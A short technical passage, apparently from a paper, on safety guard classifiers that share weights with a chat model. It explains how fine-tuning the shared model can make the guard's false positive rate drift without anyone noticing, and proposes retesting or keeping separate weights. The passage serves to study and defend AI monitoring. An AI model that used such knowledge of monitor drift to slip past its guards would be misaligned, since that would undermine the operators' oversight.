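Separate paths keep the guard's training from affecting the chat model, but changes to the chat model can still affect the guard. If the operator later fine-tunes the shared weights to make the chatbot better at customer service, the old adapters will run on a network they weren't trained with. This is off-task tuning of the guard, even though nobody meant to change it. Shire and Kim's results suggest that the guard's ranking might hold up while its false positive rate drifts, but they tested simple probes on averaged hidden states, and adapters spread through many layers could be more sensitive. An operator can avoid the risk by keeping a copy of the original weights for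 the guard, but this uses up the memory that sharing was supposed to save. The alternative is to retest the guard after every update to the chat model and reset its threshold or retrain its adapters if necessary.
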